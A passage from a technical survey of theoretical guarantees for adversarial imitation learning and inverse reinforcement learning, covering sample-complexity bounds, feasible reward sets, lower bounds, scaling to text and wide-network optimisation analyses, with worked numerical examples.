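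A small distance limits the loss of value only if the class can express the true reward. Xu, Li and Yu require only that the true reward equal a weighted sum of functions in R plus a constant. If c is the smallest possible total of the absolute weights in such a sum, the loss of value is at most c/(1 − γ) times the right-hand side above. For γ = 0.99 and a true reward in R, the bound with 73,000 pairs allows a loss of up to 10 from these two sources, on a scale from −100 to 100.

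The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the main theoretical argument for adversarial imitation over *behavioural cloning*, which trains a policy by supervised learning to predict the expert's action in each state. A cloned policy that makes one mistake may reach states that no demonstration covers and make further mistakes there. Xu, Li and Yu prove a bound for cloning that grows with 1/(1 − γ)², and give an example in which the loss is that large. At γ = 0.99, the factor for cloning is 10,000, compared with 100 for adversarial imitation.

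They also compared the methods on three simulated walking tasks with three expert trajectories each. As γ approached 1, cloning fell behind GAIL, but it was competitive with many demonstrations. The advantage over cloning does not always hold in theory either. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Foster, Block and Misra in which cloning a deterministic expert needs a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε and no interaction with the environment.

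### Samples that depend on each other

This theorem assumes that the m pairs are drawn independently, but consecutive steps of a trajectory are not independent. Keeping a single randomly chosen step from each trajectory would give independent pairs, but 73,000 pairs would then require 73,000 demonstrations. Chen and colleagues instead use whole trajectories. They assume that the expert's process is stationary and that the dependence between its steps decays exponentially with the time between them, a condition called mixing.

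Their proof cuts every trajectory into blocks and separates the odd-numbered blocks from the even-numbered ones. Two neighbouring odd blocks have a whole even block between them, which is long enough for the process to forget most of what came before. The proof can therefore treat the odd blocks as independent, at the price of a slightly higher failure probability, and then do the same for the even ones. In the simplest case, where dependence falls by a factor of e every t steps, n trajectories of H steps count as about

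m = nH/(t × ln(H/δ))

independent pairs. The two-minute demonstration in Abbeel and Ng's driving simulator had 1,200 snapshots. If dependence fell by a factor of e every second, or ten snapshots, these would count as about 12 independent pairs.

Stationarity suits walking better than a task with a beginning and an end. The robot in the small grid reaches the charger and stays there, so its long-run average contains only the charger, and its route has no effect on the distance.

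Chen and colleagues bound the excess distance by the training gap plus a term of order B√(ln N(R)/m) and a confidence term of order B√(ln(1/δ)/m), where m is the effective count, N(R) is the covering number of the reward class and B is the largest reward. For k fixed features, the covering-number term grows with √k. The Rademacher argument avoids the √k factor when the norms are bounded, so part of the dependence on k comes from the method of proof.

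For networks with L layers of width W, each with norm at most 1, ln N(R) is of order W²L, roughly the number of weights, times a logarithm. Chen and colleagues used a reward network with hidden layers of 1,024 and 512 units. Their features of states and actions have length at most 1, so the distance cannot exceed 2.8. With W = 1,024, L = 3 and the hidden constant set to 1, the bound on the distance falls to 1 at about 42 million effectively independent pairs. They had 500 trajectories per task, so each would have to contribute 84,000 such pairs.

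GAIL learned all three of their tasks anyway. They also tested a version that froze the first two layers at random values and trained only the last, which makes the reward linear in random features. The fully trained network did slightly better on these tasks, but its training was less stable and took longer.

### Choosing how rich the class should be

If R contains only constant functions, every policy has distance zero from the expert, with no estimation error, even if it never does anything the expert does. The theorem of Xu, Li and Yu gives no guarantee about value here, because no sum of constants equals a reward that varies. Chen and colleagues make the same point about small networks, under which the measured distance between two policies can be small even when the policies are not close.

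At the other extreme, R could contain every function between −1 and 1 on a grid of 128 by 128 cells with four actions. Its Rademacher complexity is at most √(SA/m), so the bound depends on S and A again, and the four copies of this term add up to 0.1 only at about 105 million sampled pairs. With fewer samples than the grid's 65,536 state-action pairs, most of the sampled pairs may be distinct, and the class can then match almost any pattern of random signs.

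Scaling down the functions in R does not help. If we halve every function, the complexity and confidence terms halve, but c doubles because the true reward needs weights twice as large, so the product stays the same. A class helps only if it can express the true reward with small weights while fitting noise poorly, and whether it can depends on the task.

For deep networks, Xu, Li and Yu rely on a 2017 theorem by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky. A layer's *spectral norm* is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can lengthen a vector. If each of L layers has spectral norm at most b, the network can stretch differences between inputs by a factor of up to b^L. Its *spectral complexity* is then of order L^1.5 × b^(L−1) times a second matrix norm, which the table below sets to 1.

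| Layers L | Norm b per layer | Spectral complexity | Pairs for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 32 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 2 | 16,000 | 26 billion |
| 50 | 1 | 354 | 12.5 million |
| 50 | 2 | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10³⁶ |

The last column divides the complexity by √m and ignores constants and logarithms. Xu, Li and Yu print the term with m instead of √m, but that rate is too fast because even for linear functions, Rademacher complexity falls only as 1/√m. Bartlett and colleagues' theorem contains a further factor, the combined length of the inputs, which is √m for m inputs of length 1.

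The counts are still optimistic. The second matrix norm is the sum of the lengths of a matrix's rows, which equals 1,000 for a layer that copies 1,000 inputs unchanged.

With 10,000 pairs, the ten-layer network with b = 2 has a complexity term of about 160. If we clip its output to the range from −1 to 1, the distance cannot exceed 2, so the bound is vacuous. Without clipping, the output can reach 1,024, so a term of 160 looks less bad. The clipped case is closer to practice because a discriminator outputs a probability.

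Xu, Li and Yu saw no significant effect from removing layers, although the formula predicts a large benefit. They did see an effect from a gradient penalty, a term in the training objective that penalises slopes far from 1 and so pushes the discriminator towards the 1-Lipschitz class. On the walking tasks, moderate weights on the penalty (0.1 or 1) gave better policies than no penalty or a weight of 10. With three random seeds per setting, this is modest evidence that a class can be too rich or too poor, and it does not show that the spectral formula predicts how much to restrict the class.

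### When the learner has to explore

The theorems so far do not cover how the learner finds a good policy when it does not know the environment's transition rule. We then have to count both the number n of demonstrations and the number of exploration episodes it needs.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning for Online and Offline Setting*, give bounds on both for linear classes. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features of the state and action, and that each transition probability is a weighted sum of k known features of the state, action and next state. Each round, their algorithm makes actions with high estimated value more likely, runs the new policy once, and re-estimates the values with a bonus for poorly explored situations. It then moves the reward weights in the direction

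expert's average features − features of the learner's latest trajectory

and shortens them if they exceed the permitted length. This is feature matching again, with one small step per round in place of a full planning problem.

They prove that the average gap over K episodes is of order H²k^1.5/√K + H^1.5 k/√n, up to logarithms. The second term does not shrink with K, so exploration cannot make up for too few demonstrations. The assumption about transitions also covers tabular processes, but only with one feature for every combination of state, action and next state, which would mean 80 features for the two-by-two grid.

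They also study a learner that cannot explore and has only the expert demonstrations and an additional set of recorded trajectories. This learner subtracts the bonus instead of adding it, to avoid situations that the recorded trajectories barely cover. If those trajectories cover the expert's behaviour poorly, part of the error remains however many demonstrations there are.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation*, extend this to arbitrary classes with an algorithm called OPT-AIL. It produces a sequence of guessed rewards and policies and returns one of the policies at random. They split the expected loss of value into two averages over the rounds:

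loss = (gap under the true reward − gap under the guessed reward) + gap under the guessed reward

Each gap is the expert's value minus the learner's. OPT-AIL controls the bracket by picking rewards with a *no-regret* method, whose average performance approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. The true reward is one of those fixed choices, so in the long run the average gap under the guessed rewards is almost as large as under the true reward. OPT-AIL must then find a policy that does well under each guess.

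OPT-AIL fits a function Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. Q should equal the reward plus the best Q at the next step, and the *Bellman error* is the squared violation of this equation on past data. The algorithm minimises the Bellman error minus a multiple of the value that Q predicts at the start, so among functions that fit the data about equally well, it favours one that predicts a high return. The policy then acts on that prediction. If the prediction was wrong, the new trajectory raises the function's Bellman error and rules it out.

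The proof needs four assumptions:

- The reward class contains the true reward.
- The Q class contains the optimal Q for every reward in the reward class.
- Applying one step of the Bellman equation to a function in the Q class gives another function in the class (*Bellman completeness*).
- The process has a small *generalised eluder coefficient* G. This number limits how much a function that fits all earlier data can still overestimate the value of the next policy, added up over the rounds.

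Under these assumptions, the numbers in the last row of the table are enough, up to logarithmic factors. The optimisation errors of the two fitting steps are added to ε. The final column uses H = 100 and k = 20, sets constants and logarithms to 1, and sets ε to a tenth of the largest possible return. That return is √k times larger in the setting of Liu and colleagues because rewards there can reach √k.

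| Setting | Demonstrations | Exploration episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear rewards and transition probabilities, Liu and colleagues | H³k²/ε² | H⁴k³/ε² | 200,000 and 400 million |
| Linear MDP, OPT-AIL | H²k/ε² | H⁵k²/ε² | 2,000 and 40 billion |
| General classes, OPT-AIL | H² ln N(R)/ε² | H⁴G ln(N(Q)N(R))/ε² | depends on the classes |

A linear MDP is a decision process whose transitions and rewards are linear in the same known features. The two linear rows rest on different assumptions about transitions, so they cannot be used to rank the algorithms. If we count weights, a reward network with a million weights has a log covering number of roughly a million, and the bound in the general row comes to about 100 million demonstrations. Xu, Zhang and colleagues suggest using the covering bound for neural networks from Bartlett and colleagues, which makes the number of demonstrations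 depend on the product of the layer norms.

The coefficient G is harder to quantify. The paper lists tabular processes, linear MDPs and one other family as cases where G is small, but it does not list general deep networks. It also acknowledges its reliance on Bellman completeness as a limitation. This condition is awkward because enlarging the Q class to satisfy it for some functions adds new functions that must satisfy it too.

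They tested a practical version on eight simulated control tasks, with between one and ten expert trajectories. It matched or beat earlier deep imitation methods on all eight. On three of them, including a one-legged hopping robot, it was the only method in the comparison to come close to the expert's performance from a single trajectory. With one trajectory, the error the theorem permits is larger than the largest possible return, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The practical version also replaces the exact minimisations with gradient steps and adds a gradient penalty, so its success is stronger evidence for the design than for the bound.

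### The discriminator as a reward

All these guarantees concern the policy. Even the term that Xu, Zhang and colleagues call the reward error in OPT-AIL's decomposition compares two gaps in value. It is zero whenever the learner's occupancy equals the expert's, even if the guessed reward is very different from the true one.

Suppose that, during training, a learner imitating the coin-tossing robot on the small grid always goes right first. The best discriminator assigns "top left, right" a 2/3 probability of coming from the learner, since the learner does this every time and the expert half the time. The reward −ln D is therefore 0.41 for going right and 0.69 for staying at the charger. It is unbounded for going down first, because the learner never does that. The true reward is 1 at the charger and 0 elsewhere. Here the discriminator's reward mostly measures which of the expert's actions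 the learner still takes too rarely, whereas *A Survey of Imitation Learning* describes GAIL's reward as measuring how well the agent imitates the expert.

Once the learner also tosses a coin, the formula for the best discriminator gives 1/2 for every state-action pair that the learner and the expert visit, so the reward is 0.69 everywhere on their routes. For pairs that neither visits, the formula is zero divided by zero and the objective puts no constraint on D. A new robot that received 0.69 at every step would score as well standing still as driving to the charger. In tasks where an episode can end early, a constant positive reward even favours delaying the end. The R-distance has a similar problem because, at a perfect match, every reward in R gives a gap of zero. All of them are therefore maximisers, and the final reward depends on the history of training.

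Ho and Ermon's entropy bonus changes this somewhat, because the policy then settles at slightly more random behaviour than the expert's, and the discriminator keeps a small signal that holds it there. This signal carries information about a reward that would explain the policy, but it shrinks as the weight on the bonus shrinks, and estimation error in the discriminator can easily exceed it.

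## Bounds that count states and actions, 2021 to 2023

A discriminator can train an excellent imitator even when the resulting reward is constant along the expert's route. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) sought guarantees about the reward itself in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*. Unlike a copied policy, an inferred reward can help explain the expert's decisions and can be used to teach the same task in a different environment.

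They illustrated the second use on a three-by-three grid with an obstacle in the middle cell. The obstacle pushed the agent back with probability 0.8 in the expert's environment, and with probability 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 in the learner's test environment. Behavioural cloning got worse as the difference between the two probabilities grew, because the best route depends on how easily the agent can get past the obstacle. A reward inferred from the same expert led to an optimal policy.

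To prove results about the reward, these researchers went back to tabular methods, which have no features or networks to choose badly, so all of the error comes from sampling. But the bounds again depend on the number of states, S, and the number of actions, A.

### All the rewards that fit

Ng and Russell's inequalities can test whether a given reward belongs to the feasible reward set, the set of all rewards under which the expert's policy is optimal. Metelli and colleagues derived a formula that generates its members, and Lindner, Krause and Ramponi (2022), in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapted it to a fixed horizon. A reward is feasible exactly when there are numbers V and non-negative penalties such that, for every state s, action a and step h,

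r(s, a) at step h = V(s) at step h − average of V over the next states at step h + 1 − penalty(s, a) at step h

where V is zero after the last step and the penalty applies only to actions that the expert never takes in s. (Lindner and colleagues print a plus sign before the average, but it should be a minus.) V is the expert's value function, the total reward that the expert expects from that state and step onwards. The first two terms make all actions equally good, since the immediate reward compensates for any difference in what follows. The penalty then makes the avoided actions worse.

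In the earlier example with the states Left and Right, the best plan is to switch to Right and stay there. V is 2 in Left at step 1 and 1 in both states at step 2. The formula gives switching at step 1 a reward of 2 − 1 = 1. Staying gets 2 − 1 minus the penalty, so a penalty of 1 produces the original reward of 0. If V is instead 0 in Left at step 1, −1 in Left at step 2 and −4 in Right at step 2, and every penalty is still 1, the formula produces the shaped rewards from the same table.

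Shaping therefore changes V but not the penalties. The penalties are a second source of ambiguity, because a perfect expert's behaviour shows that staying is no better than switching, but not how much worse staying is.

The resulting set is very large. With S = 100, A = 4 and H = 10, a reward table has 4,000 entries. If the expert takes one action in each state, the formula has 1,000 free values and 3,000 free penalties, also 4,000 in total. Even unlimited observation of this expert determines only the signs of 3,000 combinations of entries, not the value of any single entry.

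The definition also assumes that the expert is exactly optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead builds a feasible set from several suboptimal demonstrators.

### The distance between two sets

The learner estimates the transition probabilities and the expert's policy from samples and puts them into the formula to get an estimated set of rewards. The *Hausdorff distance* measures how far this set is from the true one. It is the largest distance from a reward in either set to the nearest reward in the other set. For example, the Hausdorff distance between the interval from 0 to 1 and the interval from 0 to 3 is 2, because every point of the shorter interval lies in the longer one, but the point 3 is 2 away from the shorter one.

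Lindner and colleagues compare the two directions to recall and precision. The estimated set must not miss any possible true reward, and it must not contain rewards that are far from all of them. Without the second condition, a learner could meet the first by returning every reward.

For given values and penalties, the true and estimated formulas can differ in two places. The first is the penalty, which the learner wrongly adds or omits if it is mistaken about whether the expert ever takes an action. How often the expert takes the action makes no difference, and one query per state is enough if the expert is deterministic. The second is the average of V over the next states, which the learner computes from estimated probabilities. Most of the samples are needed to reduce this second error.

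Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli proved in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that small errors in these two places always lead to a small Hausdorff distance when rewards lie between −1 and 1. This fails if we restrict the set to simpler rewards. Suppose the expert's action leads to state X with probability 50.25% and otherwise to state Y, while the alternative leads to each with probability 50%. If rewards depend only on the state, the expert's choice implies that X is worth at least as much as Y.

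A learner that estimates 49.75% instead of 50.25% will conclude the opposite. The true set contains the reward that is 1 in X and −1 in Y, and every reward in the estimated set differs from it by at least 1 in at least one state. A closer estimate does not help if it is still below 50%. If rewards may also depend on the action, adding 0.005 to the reward for the expert's action removes the conflict.

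The same problem affects rewards that must be the same at every step and rewards that must keep a minimum gap between the expert's actions and the others. Metelli and colleagues attribute it to estimating the set through a transition model, and they do not claim that state-only rewards are unlearnable. Restricting the reward does not necessarily reduce the number of samples needed.

### From one factor of S to two

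In their 2021 paper, Metelli and colleagues gave the learner a *generative model*, a simulator that returns a random next state for any state and action the learner chooses. The learner could also ask for the expert's action in any state. They assumed that the expert is deterministic, that the target environment's dynamics are known, and that every reward feasible in the original environment is also feasible in the target.

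Their accuracy criterion takes one reward from the true set and one from the estimated set, and requires each to have a counterpart in the other set whose optimal action values in the target environment are within ε of its own. If both environments have discount factor γ, sampling every state-action pair equally often meets this criterion with on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, or H⁴SA/ε² with H in place of 1/(1 − γ). They also tested an algorithm that concentrates its samples where they are most informative. On a chain of six states with ten actions, it came close to optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed.

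A simulator that can start in any state is often unavailable. Lindner and colleagues studied a learner that begins every episode in the same state, has to travel to the others, and sees the expert's choice in each state it reaches. Their algorithm, AceIRL, estimates how uncertain the reward of each state-action pair still is, which is roughly H divided by the square root of the number of visits. The basic version treats this uncertainty as a reward and plans a route that collects as much of it as possible. The full version predicts how much uncertainty a route would remove, and ignores policies that are clearly not optimal.

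The AceIRL paper gives a rate of H⁵SA/ε² samples for learning a policy whose action values in the starting state are within ε of the best. This equals its rate for uniform sampling with a simulator, but the two methods needed very different numbers of samples in some experiments. In an environment with four paths, AceIRL needed about 10,800 samples to bring the loss of value below 40% of the largest possible loss, compared with about 17,800 for random exploration and 1,900 for uniform sampling with a simulator. On a small grid, AceIRL was no better than random exploration.

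Both rates contain a single S, and whether that is enough depends on whether V is fixed before the data arrive. Suppose an action leads to each of 100 states with equal probability, and the learner draws 1,000 next states. If V is fixed in advance at +1 in half of the states and −1 in the other half, the learner's estimate of V's average will typically be off by about 0.025.

The Hausdorff distance, however, depends on the worst reward in the set, and so on the worst V for the particular sample. That V is +1 wherever the sample has too many visits and −1 wherever it has too few, so the errors in all 100 probabilities add up to about 0.25. This error is ten times as large as before, and removing that increase takes 100 times as many samples, which is a factor of S. The earlier formula for M candidates gives the same result, because there are 2 to the power of S patterns of signs and ln M is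 therefore about 0.69 × S.

The full rate follows in three steps.

1. Values can be as large as H, so an error of at most ε in each reward requires the errors in the next-state probabilities to add up to at most about ε/H.
2. For one action in one state at one step, this takes a number of samples of order H²(S + log(1/δ))/ε².
3. There are SA state-action pairs and H steps, and the transition probabilities may be different at each step, so we multiply by HSA.

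The total is

H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε²

The S outside the brackets is the number of states the learner has to sample. The S inside comes from estimating a probability for each possible next state. If the dynamics are the same at every step, the learner can pool its samples across steps, which reduces H³ to H². In 2023, Metelli and colleagues proved that uniform sampling with a simulator achieves these rates up to logarithmic factors.

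In *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) found that the bound from Lindner and colleagues was missing a factor of S, because their proof did not control the error for all value functions V at once. The corrected rate is H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, or H⁵S²A/ε² samples.

Zhao and colleagues also objected to the older criterion because its error is zero whenever the learner estimates the expert's policy correctly, even if its model of the dynamics is completely wrong. In one of their examples, every action leads to state 1, but the learner's model predicts state 2. The error is zero under the older criterion and at least 1 under theirs.

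### Why fewer samples cannot be enough

In their 2023 paper, Metelli and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order by constructing two kinds of problem that are hard to tell apart from small samples. In both, the expert always takes the same action, and the learner already knows this.

In the first kind, each action leads to one of two states with equal probability, except that one unknown action is slightly more likely to lead to the first state. If the first state is valuable, the reward for that action has to be lower to keep the expert's choice optimal, so the learner has to identify the action. Identifying it reliably among A actions accounts for the factor A log(1/δ).

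In the second kind, the expert's action leads to each of roughly S next states with equal probability. Every other action makes some of these states slightly more likely and others slightly less likely, in an unknown pattern. The learner must distinguish a number of patterns that grows exponentially with S, so it needs on the order of S bits of information for every action. Repeating both constructions in many states, and at many steps if the dynamics vary between steps, gives the full expression.

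The learner knows the expert's policy from the start, so all of the difficulty comes from the unknown dynamics. The lower bound therefore counts queries to the simulator, not demonstrations. It holds only for ε up to 1/64, δ up to 1/32, at least 9 states and a horizon of at least 12.

### Learning from recorded trajectories

Zhao and colleagues also studied a learner with no access to the environment. It has n recorded trajectories from some *behaviour policy* and information about the expert's choice in each recorded state. The learner cannot estimate rewards in states that the trajectories never reach, so no guarantee can cover every entry of the table.

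Their criterion pairs each true reward with the estimated reward that has the same V and penalties. It then compares the value functions under the two rewards, averaged over the states that a chosen policy visits.

Their algorithm subtracts a safety margin from every estimated reward, so that with high probability no estimate exceeds the true reward. Without this margin, a planner might favor a rarely recorded state because the learner has overestimated its reward. If the estimates are never too high and are accurate along a near-optimal policy, planning with them gives a near-optimal policy for the true reward.

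The required number of trajectories is of order H⁴SC log N/ε². C measures coverage. It is the ratio of the chosen policy's probability of visiting a state-action pair at a given step to the behaviour policy's, summed over all pairs and steps and divided by HS. N is the covering number of the allowed value functions. If all value functions are allowed, log N is of order S up to a logarithmic factor, and the rate contains S² again. If they lie in a k-dimensional space, log N is roughly k, which replaces one factor of S. The other factor remains because the algorithm still keeps separate counts for every state.

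When the data are a deterministic expert's own trajectories, C is 1. If rewards are also at most 1, the rate improves to H³S log N/ε², with no factor of A, because the estimates have to be accurate only at the state-action pairs the expert visits.

When the learner can explore, Zhao and colleagues first find a policy that covers the environment well, then apply the offline method to the data that policy collects. The table compares the access, criterion and rate in each case.

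| Work | Access | What must be accurate | Rate, up to logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metelli and colleagues, 2021 | Simulator, known target environment | Optimal action values in the target, for a given pair of rewards | H⁴SA/ε² samples |
| Lindner and colleagues, 2022 | Exploration from a starting state | Action values of the learned policy in the starting state | H⁴S²A/ε² episodes, as corrected |
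| Metelli and colleagues, 2023 | Simulator | Every entry of every reward in either set | H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² samples |
| Zhao and colleagues, offline | Recorded trajectories | Values along one chosen policy | H⁴SC log N/ε² trajectories |
| Zhao and colleagues, online | Exploration from a starting state | Values along every policy | H⁴SA log N/ε² episodes |

The last rate requires ε to be at most 1/(H⁹(SA)⁶). For S = 100, A = 4 and H = 10, that is about 2 × 10⁻²⁵, far below any accuracy a user would need. Zhao and colleagues' lower bounds contain the smaller of S and A where the upper bounds contain S, so it remains open whether their criterion requires the second factor of S in problems with more states than actions.

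### A hundred cells and a hundred tokens

Consider a grid of S = 100 cells with A = 4 actions, a horizon of H = 10, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The rate in the 2023 paper by Metelli and colleagues gives

10³ × 100 × 4 × (100 + 3)/0.5² ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸

samples, up to constants, or about 41,000 for each action in each cell at each step. With the constants and logarithms of the upper bound included, the total is roughly 30 billion. The lower bound does not cover this case, because ε and δ are too large and the horizon is too short. The guarantee is also weak. Rewards lie between −1 and 1, so an error of 0.5 is a quarter of the range, and a policy that is optimal for such a reward could lose up to 10 on a scale from −10 to 10.

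Much of this number comes from allowing a move to lead to any of the 100 cells. On an ordinary grid, a move ends in one of at most five cells. If the learner knows this, the same argument works with 5 in place of the S inside the brackets, and the expression falls to about 13 million. If the dynamics are also the same at every step, it falls to 1.3 million.

For text, the state is everything written so far and the action is the next token. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens, and each is a separate state-action pair at the last step. A tabular method cannot collect even one sample of each pair.

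Text is easier in one respect than the problems behind the lower bound, because its dynamics are known. Writing a token adds it to the text, so the factor for estimating next-state probabilities disappears and the lower bound does not apply. But a tabular learner still has to observe what the expert writes after each of about 10⁴⁶⁵ beginnings of 99 tokens. Even if the learner ignored nonsensical text and only ten tokens were plausible at each position, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰ sequences.

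The lower bound applies to the class of all possible tables, and it shows that unstructured rewards and dynamics cannot be learned at a scale close to that of language. In the hard problems used to prove it, data from one state and action do not help predict another. If the dynamics follow a pattern that rules out such problems, the proof no longer applies, and far fewer samples may be enough. Proving that fewer are enough requires a new upper bound for each kind of structure. In 2024, Lazzati and colleagues noted that no existing algorithm for estimating the feasible set could scale to large state spaces.

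## Training very wide reward networks, 2020 to 2025

Sample bounds for neural networks do not depend on the number of states and actions, but they assume that training succeeds. Xu, Li and Yu's theorem, for example, includes a training gap but does not bound its size.

Suppose the coin-tossing robot on the small grid happens to go right first in 7 of 10 demonstrations. The reward that makes these demonstrations most likely predicts 70%, while the truth is 50%. The difference of 20 points is *statistical error*, and more training cannot remove it. If training stops early at a reward that predicts 60%, the 10 points between 60% and 70% are *optimisation error*, and more demonstrations cannot remove it. (Here the two errors happen to partly cancel.)

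Let L be the average log-likelihood over all the behaviour the expert might show, and L̂ the average over the n demonstrations. Then

L(true) − L(learned) = [L(true) − L̂(true)] + [L̂(true) − L̂(learned)] + [L̂(learned) − L(learned)]

The first and third brackets are statistical. The second depends on the optimiser and is hard to control because a network's likelihood can have many local peaks as a function of its weights. Papers from 2020 onwards control it by making the network extremely wide.

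### A wide network as a linear model

Close to its starting weights θ₀, a network f is approximately equal to its first-order expansion:

f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀)

The right-hand side is linear in the weights θ, though it may be a complicated function of the input x. The gradient at initialization acts as a fixed list of features, like those in Abbeel and Ng's method, except that they come from the randomly drawn initial weights instead of a designer.

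A single ReLU unit outputs max(0, w·x). With x = (0.6, 0.8) and starting weights w = (1, −0.5), the output is 0.2 and the gradient with respect to the weights is x. The first-order expansion around the starting weights is exact as long as the unit stays on. For example, if training moves the weights to (0.9, −0.4), the unit and the expansion both give 0.22. At (0.5, −0.5), however, the unit has switched off and gives 0, while the expansion gives −0.1.

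A network of W such units adds their outputs with fixed random signs and divides the sum by √W. To raise the output by 1 for one input, each of the roughly W/2 active units has to move by about 2/√W, which is 0.02 with 10,000 units and 0.2 with 100. For ten-dimensional inputs of length 1 and the usual random start, about 5% of the units in the larger network begin close enough to their switching point for the move to switch them on or off, compared with 47% in the smaller one. The linear model is more accurate for wider networks because a smaller share of their units can switch.

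This is known as the *neural tangent regime*, after the kernel formed by the inner products of the gradients. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call it "lazy training" in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* and show that it comes from scaling, not from width itself. If we divide by W instead of √W, each active unit has to move by about 2 however wide the network is, so many units switch and the linear model fails.

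A wider reward network does not necessarily need more demonstrations. If the network's output is divided by √W, where W is the width, and inputs have length 1, then the gradient features have length at most 1. If the weights also stay within a distance B of their starting values, the model that is linear in these features has Rademacher complexity at most B/√n on n samples, for any W. This bound does not determine how large B must be for the model to approximate the true reward well.

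### The first guarantee for adversarial imitation

Chen and colleagues had shown only that their adversarial training approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the solution may be poor. In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning with Neural Networks*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) proved convergence to a global optimum. They used two-layer ReLU networks for the policy, the reward and the action values Q, all initialized with the same random weights. Each round estimates Q for the current policy and reward, then updates the policy and the reward once each.

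After K rounds, the R-distance between the expert and an equal mixture of the learned policies is of order 1/√K, plus a bias from the penalty on the reward. The required width is of order B^10 × K^6. With B and all constants set to 1, a distance of 0.1 takes 100 rounds and a trillion units. Halving the distance multiplies the rounds by 4 and the width by 4,096. Networks this wide are impractical, so the theorem is better read as a statement about the limit of infinite width.

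The proof also assumes that the learner keeps visiting the places the expert visits. More exactly, in every round, the ratio of the expert's visiting probabilities to the learner's, squared and averaged over the learner's visits, must stay bounded. The theorem takes this bound as given, whereas an algorithm that explores would have to achieve it. The proof also requires the transitions to belong to a version of the linear MDP with infinitely many random features.

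Like the other guarantees for adversarial imitation, the theorem covers the policy and not the reward.

### Maximum likelihood as a two-level problem

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Overparameterization*, aimed at the reward as well. They search for the reward weights θ that maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations (the upper level). The likelihood depends on the policy that maximises reward plus entropy under θ (the lower level). Solving the lower level afresh for every θ is expensive, so their main algorithm takes one small step on each level per round:

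1. It samples one transition and moves the Q-network towards the current reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This is one step of *soft Q-learning*, where "soft" means that values include the entropy bonus. If the Q-weights leave a ball of radius B around their start, it pulls them back.
2. It sets the policy's action probabilities proportional to exp(Q), which is the noisy-expert model with β = 1.
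3. It draws one trajectory from the demonstrations and one from the new policy.
4. It adds up the reward network's gradients along each trajectory, with discounting, and moves θ in the direction of the expert's sum minus the learner's.

Both networks have two layers, and training changes only the first layer, leaving the output signs fixed. In the linear regime, the reward gradients are fixed features, so step 4 is the same feature matching used in the 2000s, but with random features.

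The two levels have different step sizes, and the intention is that the policy keeps up with a slowly changing reward. The main theorem bounds the squared gradient of the likelihood, averaged over K rounds, by terms of order

K^(−1/8) + W^(−1/2) + B^1.5 × W^(−1/2) + B^1.25 × W^(−1/4)

Reducing this to ε requires on the order of ε⁻⁸ rounds for a very wide network. With ε = 0.1 and constants of 1, the bound is 100 million rounds. Halving ε multiplies it by 256, to 25.6 billion.

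An earlier version of the algorithm in the same paper takes k + 2 Q-learning steps in round k. It needs ε⁻⁴ rounds, or 10,000 in the example, for a total of about 50 million Q-learning steps. By these bounds, the one-step version is simpler but does not take fewer Q-learning steps overall.

The remaining terms do not shrink with more training. The last one falls to 0.1 at a width of 10,000 units when B = 1 and at a billion units when B = 10. Halving it requires 16 times the width.

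### From a zero gradient to a global optimum

A small gradient shows only that training has nearly stopped. Other recent analyses also stop at this point, and *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds the same kind of average squared gradient. To go further, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues rewrite the likelihood as a minimum over policies:

L̂(θ) = min over π of [expert's total reward − (π's total reward + π's entropy)]

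If the reward is linear in θ, the bracket is a linear function of θ for each fixed policy. The minimum of linear functions is concave, so it has no local maximum below the global maximum. A wide network is nearly linear in θ, so its likelihood should be nearly concave, and a point with zero gradient should be close to the global maximum.

The headline rate does not include the extra rounds that the conversion requires. For a concave function, the shortfall from the maximum is at most the length of the gradient times the distance to the maximiser, so a squared gradient of ε allows a shortfall of order √ε. Reducing the shortfall to ε takes on the order of ε⁻¹⁶ rounds, so halving the target shortfall multiplies the bound by 65,536.

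Kang gives another argument, which uses the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition instead of concavity. Under this condition, the squared gradient norm is at least a constant times the shortfall, so a small gradient implies a small shortfall. Wide networks in the lazy regime satisfy the condition if their activations are smooth, which excludes ReLU, but this is shown only on a fixed, finite set of data points, so this result too is about fitting the data at hand.

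### Problems with scaling and exploration

In the main text of the 2025 paper, both networks divide by W, while parts of the appendix divide by √W. The difference matters because, with division by W, the reward's gradient has length at most 1/√W, so the likelihood's squared gradient is at most 4/(W(1 − γ)²) for any weights. For W = 10,000 and γ = 0.9, that is 0.04. The width terms in the theorem, with B and the constants set to 1, allow 0.12, so an untrained network would satisfy the bound. Within a ball of radius 1, the Q-network's output changes by at most 0.01, so the policy still chooses almost uniformly at random.

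Dividing by √W removes this problem but breaks the paper's argument for near-concavity. Under the paper's own scaling, that argument bounds the difference between the gradients of the network and its linear model by 2/√W. With division by √W, the bound becomes 2, which does not shrink as W grows. Zhang, Cai and colleagues proved near-linearity with division by √W, with an error of order B^1.5 × W^(−1/4), so a corrected theorem seems achievable, though it would probably need much wider networks. Some error terms in the 2020 theorem shrink only as W^(−1/8), and reducing them to 0.1 requires 100 million units even with B = 1.

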